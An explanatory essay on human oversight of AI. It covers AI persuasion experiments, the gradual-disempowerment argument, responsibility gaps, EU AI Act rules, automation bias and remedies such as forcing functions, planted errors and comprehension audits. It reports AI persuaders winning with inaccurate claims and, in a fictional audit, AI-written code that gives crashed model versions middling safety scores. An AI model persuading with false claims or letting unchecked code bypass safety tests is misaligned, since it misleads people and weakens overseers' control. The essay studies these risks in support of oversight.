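The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. Go professionals seem to have learned more from Go programs, but they had years to do it.

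The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI's replies about as short and slow as the debaters', it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims per conversation changed people's minds more. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

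In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But this fading would come too late for a council that voted the day after its briefing and signed a 20-year contract.

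These experiments involved paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a councillor who has worked on transport for years may be harder to persuade. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. The experiments also don't show that AI systems push people towards particular views unasked. But they do show that a councillor finding a case convincing is poor evidence that it is sound. The researchers point out that even if both sides of a dispute use the best AI, its developers could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions it will argue for.

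### Gradual disempowerment

The council can still refuse the plan, vote out the system's supporters, or go back to human planners. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose this kind of control without any AI seizing power or anyone deciding to give control up.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI can do this work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, who lose some bargaining power each time it does. Suppose most of the city's tax revenue comes from residents' wages today, but from data centres in 20 years. The council would then lose less revenue if residents moved away, and more if the data centres did. Residents could still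 vote, but the companies that run the data centres might have more influence over what the candidates offered.

Institutions also affect one another. A city that kept its slower human planners might lose investment to one that didn't, and companies that grew richer from AI could spend more on changing the law. A council might therefore see the danger and still be unable to avoid it alone.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that the process could begin while people are still doing the work. If teams that let AI shape their judgements outcompete people working without it, more of the economy could come to reflect values that nobody on those teams holds. The researchers' data on conversations don't test this prediction.

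The main objection is that people could use AI to defend their interests. A resident who could never have read a 900-page transport plan could ask her own system how it would affect her street, and thousands of residents could use such systems to organise against the plan. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, it isn't clear why people would let institutions stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues' concern about competition is a partial answer, because residents may all want something that no city can do alone without falling behind other cities. But countries have sometimes agreed to limit such competition, for example through fishing quotas and minimum taxes.

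People can also keep political power without doing economically useful work. Pensioners vote, own property and have considerable influence in many democracies. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because pensioners once worked and most workers expect to become pensioners. Workers therefore have a reason to support generous pensions that an AI system replacing them does not have.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a plausible account of how people could lose power, but there is little evidence that this is happening. Evidence from earlier technologies can't settle the question, because those technologies replaced only some workers, never nearly all of them at once.

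### Responsibility gaps

Suppose the council builds the ring road and it floods a neighbourhood because the AI system misjudged how the land drains. Residents will want someone to answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when machines learn, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible, a problem he called the responsibility gap. People usually blame a manufacturer for a faulty design and an operator for misuse, because each could have foreseen the harm and prevented it. But a learning machine's behaviour also depends on what it has learned, so its manufacturer may be unable to predict that behaviour and its operator unable to control it.

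The gap in responsibility is narrower than it seems, because somebody chose to use a machine they couldn't predict. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden is responsible for the risk he created, even if he couldn't have known when it would escape. Similarly, the councillors can answer for relying on the system without an independent drainage survey, even though they couldn't have found the error themselves.

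The law can also make companies pay for harm without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. The directive requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective in some cases where technical complexity makes the defect too difficult to prove.

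In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in a paper that grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. If the council cares about schools and learns that the road would run past one, the system should take this into account. The second, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises their responsibility for its effects.

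Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A modern lift can meet both without an attendant, because it goes where its passengers want and engineers understand how it might fail. The hospital doctor who signs doses she can't assess may have less control than the lift's engineers, even though she is there for every decision.

Both conditions become harder to verify as the capability gap grows. The councillors can tell the system to give more weight to schools and see whether the plan changes. But if they can't judge the new plan, they can't tell whether it protects the schools or only mentions them more often. Tracing is also harder to verify because AI systems' abilities are uneven enough to surprise even the companies that build them, so perhaps nobody understands what a system can do well enough to take responsibility for its plans.

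### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes an institution blames the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures and protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the system.

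One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the crew had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but a full account also includes the role of the automation, which had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then disconnected when doing so was especially difficult.

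The hospital doctor could become a crumple zone too. If a dose kills a patient, an investigator may find that the developers couldn't have predicted it and that the hospital followed its procedures, but the doctor's signature will be on the order. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm they have no ability to prevent. Removing the doctor's signature wouldn't make patients safer, but it would make it easier to see that nobody was checking the doses.

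### What the EU requires of overseers

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act says that people must be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively. These include many of the systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and the courts. The supplier must design the system so that overseers can

- understand what it can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias
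- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. In general, a system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly later. The European Commission says systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

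Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a supplier can't avoid these duties by having a person approve whatever the system recommends. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and adding a requirement for human involvement doesn't alone change it. Some minor tasks are exempt. For example, a system that only shows a benefits officer the relevant laws may qualify as preparatory, but one that recommends a decision on a particular application doesn't, even if the officer has the final say.

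Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, reads the draft as saying that a system stays high-risk if the person added to oversee it can't in fact overturn its output. The Commission's general rule is broader, because adding a person doesn't by itself change the classification, even if that person can overturn the output. A system whose overseer can't overturn its output also seems to fail Article 14, which requires that ability.

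The guidelines won't be binding, and the European Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the requirements. It intended to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. The council's planning system probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because the Act covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, and advising a council on which road to build is a different purpose.

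### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also concluded that, because of this, relying on oversight can make a faulty or unjust system seem acceptable without making it safer. An agency can tell the public that a person makes the final decision, while that person can say she followed the algorithm.

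The evidence since 2022, including Anthropic's experiment in which most testers approved a dangerous command, mostly supports the first part of Green's argument. Bauer cites a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made while using it. Article 14 requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias, but awareness does little to prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly find that governance frameworks list what overseers should be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

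Bauer adds that a regulator can easily see whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would catch a mistake. Companies therefore have reason to concentrate on the paperwork.

Green's second point applies less strongly to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone. The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks and meet standards of accuracy, so a supplier can't lawfully sell a dangerous system just because someone is watching it. The Commission's draft rules out another way of using a human to make a system look safer than it is. But the human overseer may still reassure the public, whether or not she catches any problems.

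People can also oversee a system without reviewing each decision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing outputs in real time from monitoring a system's results over weeks and changing its design. A hospital safety officer who compares death rates before and after the dosing system arrived may notice a pattern that a doctor on the ward could not see. Such oversight comes too late for the first patients, and it works only if the results become known. It wouldn't help much with a ring road, which the city builds only once.

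Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that its plans for human oversight work, and that the public should be able to review and reject the case. For the transport plan, the council could give its engineers 20 AI-drafted plans with deliberate errors and publish how many they found. Planted errors might be easier to find than real ones, so a good score wouldn't prove much. But if the engineers found only six, residents could see that the engineers' approval was a weak safeguard, even without understanding traffic models. The councillors could still decide to use the system, and residents could fairly hold them responsible for that decision.

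## What keeps people able to judge?

A council could plant errors in AI-drafted plans to learn how well its engineers check them, but it wouldn't learn how to help them check better. Psychologists, employers and regulators have tried several ways to improve checking, and others have only been proposed.

A good remedy helps people catch more of an AI's errors without making them reject more of its correct work. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. She catches 20 of the wrong ones and rejects 40 of the right ones. After her manager warns her that AI makes mistakes, she becomes more suspicious of every answer, and now catches 30 wrong ones but rejects 140 right ones. She is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Her judgement would have improved if she had caught 30 wrong answers and still rejected only 40 right ones. A study that reports only the extra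 errors caught can't distinguish these two results.

### Answering before the machine does

People who see a machine's answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little. If people record their own answer before seeing the machine's, they have to look at the evidence themselves, and their employer can later compare the two answers.

In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it helps people to record a provisional answer before seeing an AI's. Their subjects were 19 veterinary radiologists reading animals' X-rays. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. So the method seems to have made them more attached to their own answers rather than better at choosing between theirs and the AI's. It didn't make them slower.

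Having people record an answer before they see the AI's may still be worthwhile if someone else settles the disagreements. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who saw an AI's arguments before answering corrected fewer of its errors. A hospital could keep the radiologist's first answer and ask another specialist to review any case where it differs from the AI's. This would take the specialist's time, and it would miss every case where the radiologist and the AI made the same mistake.

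Writing an answer before reading the system's works only if the person can produce one. An official can't draft her own forty-year pension plan first, but she could list what she expects a good plan to include and which groups it must not harm, then check the system's plan against that list.

### Making people stop and think

Recording an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before accepting a suggestion. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs on 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, and those who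 enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and they may need the most help.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on tasks closer to an AI agent's work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group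 did both, and a fourth did neither.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both that and the "what if" question seemed to be no better and possibly worse. People thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so an employer who chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could pick the less effective one. The assumptions question may work because it makes people compare the plan with what they know about the task, while the "what if" question lets them reason about the plan without doubting it. How often each group rejected sound work matters just as much, but the experiment isn't well suited to measuring this because only two of the five tasks had no planted error, and one of those was a short warm-up.

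Forcing methods also depend on what people know. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) object that such methods assume people can recognise when a question is beyond their expertise. An employment lawyer may trust an AI's answer about tax because it seems familiar, and pausing won't give her the knowledge to check it. Yang and Ma propose adjusting the system's warnings to a profile of each user's expertise. Their pilot showed that language models can follow such a profile, but it involved no human users.

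### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can lead people to accept an AI's wrong answers, but they can also make this less likely. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Suppose an AI tells a tenant that his contract lets him leave after six months. A paragraph about its reasoning gives him more to read and may impress him, but a link to clause 14 lets him check the claim in seconds. If the clause is about parking, he will reject the answer, and if it grants the right to leave, he has a good reason to accept it. Explanations of this kind can therefore help people both reject wrong answers and accept right ones. They work when a claim rests on something a person can look up, but help much less when a judgement rests on thousands of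 faint patterns.

### Accountability

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues as experimental evidence that people who feel accountable verify more and show less automation bias.

The evidence on pilots is mixed. In the 1998 study with the false engine-fire warning, telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Employers who want careful checking should therefore be specific about what staff will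 answer for, because staff who answer mainly for speed have little reason to check.

Accountability can also lead people to reject correct work, because a reviewer who expects to be blamed for missing errors but not for causing delays has a reason to reject anything she is unsure about. Accountability also can't help her see an error that she lacks the ability to recognize.

### Planted errors

At many airports, software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, she sees a message saying it was a test. Weapons are so rare in real bags that a screener might otherwise go months without finding one.

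People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that imitated baggage screening, volunteers searching for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe's team found that rarity mostly makes people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see it. Planting more targets should therefore increase false alarms as well as catches. This is a good trade at an airport, because searching a harmless bag takes a few minutes and missing a bomb could kill hundreds of people. It would be a worse trade for someone reviewing routine emails drafted by an AI.

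Planting errors is also the most direct way to measure how well people check. If a company plants 40 errors in an agent's code and reviewers find 30, it can estimate that they catch 75% of similar errors, give or take about 13 percentage points. It should also count how much sound code they rejected over the same period. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on whatever it measures. Reviewers who learn to recognise planted errors may also stop looking for other kinds. The company must also reliably remove the planted errors that reviewers miss, or they will end up in the released software.

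### Rotating duties

People can't easily restore faded attention by trying harder, so some employers limit how long anyone watches at a time. European Union rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of viewing X-ray images before a break of at least 10 minutes from the screen. That limit fits the vigilance research that Bainbridge relied on.

People can also take turns with the machine. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy returned to the flight simulation in which people had stopped noticing an automatic system's failures. Partway through the experiment, some participants took over the engine gauges for ten minutes, then handed them back. Afterwards they caught significantly more of the system's failures than before. This is one of the more encouraging results about attention, because the remedy took only ten minutes and people still had their other work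 to do. But the study observed the benefit only for part of an experiment, not over a career, and the gauges were easy to read once someone looked at them.

### Keeping the skill

Paying attention won't help a reviewer who can no longer recognise an error. Airlines have the most experience of requiring people to practise what a machine normally does for them. Since 2019, the United States has required airline pilots to practise flying by hand in simulators in several difficult situations, including with the kind of unreliable speed readings that the crew of Air France 447 faced.

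Accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure how many such training prevents. It is also hard to measure how much practice pilots get. In 2016 the inspector general of the US transportation department reported that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. The choice of exercise matters too, because pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues had lost more of their ability to diagnose failures than of their handling skills. A drill in which the instructor announces the fault would leave out the skill that most needs practice.

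Mitchell and colleagues propose that staff who work with AI should regularly do their underlying job without it. The best evidence for unaided work comes from beginners. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the engineers who learned without AI did better on the quiz, especially on questions about finding errors, so they would plausibly catch more of an AI's mistakes, though the trial didn't test this. Nobody has established how much unaided practice is enough for experts.

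If an AI system does a task better than people, practising without it makes the results worse. Suppose AI raises the detection rate in colonoscopies from 28% to 34%, and a hospital turns it off for one examination in 20 to keep its doctors' unaided rate at 28%. The average falls from 34% to 33.7%, so about three patients in every 1,000 have a growth missed that would have been found with AI. Those patients are worse off, while the benefit goes to patients examined when the system fails. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations with known results, but that would only exercise their skill at recognising growths, not at handling the camera.

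### A minimum level of understanding

These remedies don't establish how much skill an institution's people need. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding a person in a given role must keep to oversee an AI system. That person must be able to test an answer beyond asking whether it sounds right, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another.

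The threshold doesn't require a worker to do the whole job by hand. A software developer, for example, may forget the exact wording of commands as long as she understands what the program assumes and how it could fail. Her employer would test her without AI, perhaps by putting a bug in a program and asking her to diagnose it. A similar test for a doctor might be to review a patient's chart that contains deliberate mistakes.

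Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They present a diagram but no measurements. Understanding could just as well fade gradually, with a few more errors missed each year. An employer would then still need to set a minimum level of understanding, but would do so by deciding how much risk to accept, as it does when it sets a pass mark.

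Requiring people to rebuild the reasoning is too strict for some work. Someone checking the factors of 8051 needs to be able to rebuild the method only if she might have to take over from the system.

Lin and colleagues are most convincing about how remedies lose their effect. If a company makes its staff explain their reasoning before every approval but rewards them for speed, the staff will type the same few words each time. The researchers suggest saving such prompts for cases that are new, uncertain or high-stakes. They also say that if a person can't meet the threshold, the employer should redesign the task, change her role or move the responsibility to someone who can judge, rather than leave her in place to take the blame. Under this rule, the hospital could not keep asking the doctor to sign for doses she doesn't understand.

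### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for companies that build advanced AI. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research or software and ask the people responsible to explain it. If those people can't explain it, they must stop developing it, and the company must pause any release that depends on it until they can.

The auditors would work inside the company for months and study the chosen work without telling the team. They would then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody had time to learn the answers. The team could use software to find and display its work, but not to explain it. No one would have to know everything, as long as someone could answer questions about each important part. A team that failed could appeal, and the company couldn't punish its members for the result. A unit that failed repeatedly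 would lose permission to release anything.

Nobody has yet run such an audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate one with a fictional example, which a Claude model drafted and they edited. In it, a five-person team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores each one, and automatically passes the best to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. Colleagues reviewed every change, and the code passed every automated test. The auditors chose this program because the team's output had tripled while reviewers' comments per line had fallen.

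The team's leader describes the program clearly. He says it combines accuracy, a set of regression tests and a safety score into one number because separate requirements had held up too many versions. When an auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early, the leader says the program leaves that run out of the ranking. The auditor then asks to see where the program does this.

A colleague finds the code, and it does something else. When a run stops early, the program fills in each missing score with the median from the completed runs. A version that crashed before its safety test would therefore get a middling safety score and could outrank versions that took the test. The auditor asks whether this has ever happened, and the leader doesn't know. The team fails and must fix the program, find out whether any such version reached other teams, and then show that it understands the code.

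### Does explaining show understanding?

Until the last few questions, the leader sounded as though he understood the program, and he probably thought he did. Psychologists have found that people often believe they know how everyday things such as zips and toilets work until they have to explain them step by step, so follow-up questions are a good way to find gaps. But the leader's explanation was fluent and false, and the auditor discovered this only by comparing it with the code. An audit is limited by how well the auditors know the work. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors use AI to prepare, provided they understand the work well enough to question the team themselves. If the auditors and the team both relied on the same AI summary of the program, they could share its mistakes.

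Someone can understand a piece of work and still make bad decisions about it. In the researchers' other fictional case, an engineer gets a strange test result, repeats the test, and reports only the second result. He can't justify leaving out the first. The auditors pass him with recommendations, because he knows what he did and can see the problem when they raise it. This keeps the audit focused on understanding, but it means a pass doesn't show that the auditors judged the work sound.

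Comprehension audits have no results yet on the measure applied to the other remedies. The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose wouldn't supply them, since it would mainly test whether auditors agree with one another and can finish on time. The researchers acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, this could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audit couldn't detect when they didn't. To find out which, the pilot could include some people who had studied a piece of work for only an hour, without telling the auditors, and see whether the auditors noticed. A longer trial could plant errors in the work of audited and unaudited teams and compare how many each found and how much good work each rejected.

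### What audits would cost

The pilot would involve 22 audits over about three months, taking roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. That is about 45 hours of auditing and seven hours of staff time for each piece of work. A company could not afford to audit everything this way, so Bodkin and colleagues would take a sample. If a share f of the company's work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

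1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90. Audits can therefore reliably detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they are unlikely to find a single dangerous program that nobody understands unless the auditors have some idea where to look.

Preparing for an audit would be a greater burden than the meeting itself. Staff who might face an audit would have to understand all of their important work, because they couldn't know which part the auditors would choose. They might have to turn down some of what their agents could produce. The proposal is meant to slow work down until people understand it, but a company that did this alone could fall behind its competitors. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour a law requiring audits of every leading developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both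 promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has promised to let them test what staff understand.

### Work that nobody understands

Researchers still can't fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, so comprehension audits require staff to know only as much about a model's inner workings as the industry generally does. But staff must understand the design of their work and the code that carries it out.

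That exception could grow if AI systems begin to invent training methods that no person can follow. If auditors still ask only for the industry's usual level of understanding, the team will pass while understanding less and less. If auditors insist on a real explanation, the company will have to give up these methods, however well they work. Bodkin and colleagues want people to stay in control of AI that improves AI until someone makes a strong case that it is safe without them, which suggests that the company should give up the methods.

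A blanket ban on work that nobody can explain would be too broad, because some of that work can be reliably checked. Rejecting the Navier–Stokes theorem because nobody can explain the Lean proof would make little sense. Auditors could instead ask staff to explain what the check establishes, what it assumes and what it would miss. People can do this well for a formal proof. With a new training method, they might be able to say only that the resulting model did well on tests, even though a model that behaved differently outside the tests could have done just as well. The company should then treat its understanding as inadequate, even if no human could do better.

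### When to remove the human check

All of these remedies assume that keeping a person in the process is worthwhile. That may not be true where a machine is reliably better and its errors do little harm. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people are sometimes unable to provide oversight.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors and fixes them, but whenever she overrules a correct answer, her own answer is wrong. The better the system is, the less often she can afford to do that:

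| Answers the system gets wrong | She adds more errors than she removes if she overrules more than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 correct answer in 18 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 correct answer in 198 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 correct answer in 1,998 |

Few people are accurate enough to improve on a system that is wrong once in 1,000 times, unless they have information it lacks. A remedy that makes reviewers more suspicious could do harm even if it doubled the number of errors they caught, because they might also overrule more correct answers. If a reviewer only sends doubtful answers back for another look, her mistakes delay the work instead of making it less accurate, but she still has to be paid.

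Removing the human approver can also be more honest. Nobody pretends that a person approves every decision a spam filter makes. Users accept that the filter will occasionally hide a real message, and they can look for one they are expecting. If a company dropped an approval step that caught almost no errors, its customers would no longer think a person was protecting them, and its experts would have more time for problems where they can contribute.

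Mitchell and colleagues reply to a more ambitious version of this view, in which better-behaved AI makes human oversight obsolete. They argue that this version depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that developers who train AI on people's approval still need people who can judge. This is a good reply where an error could be catastrophic or deliberate, but a weaker one for a system that sorts invoices, because the firm can measure the error rate and reverse a mistaken payment.

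The firm would still have to notice if the system got worse. Suppose it handles 10,000 invoices a month, and two accountants process a random 200 themselves before seeing the system's answers. They should find about two errors if the system gets its normal 1% wrong, and about ten if the rate rises to 5%. The accountants would also get regular practice working without the system. The firm could stop checking the other 9,800 invoices, but would have to keep paying two people who know how to do the work, even in months when they find nothing wrong.
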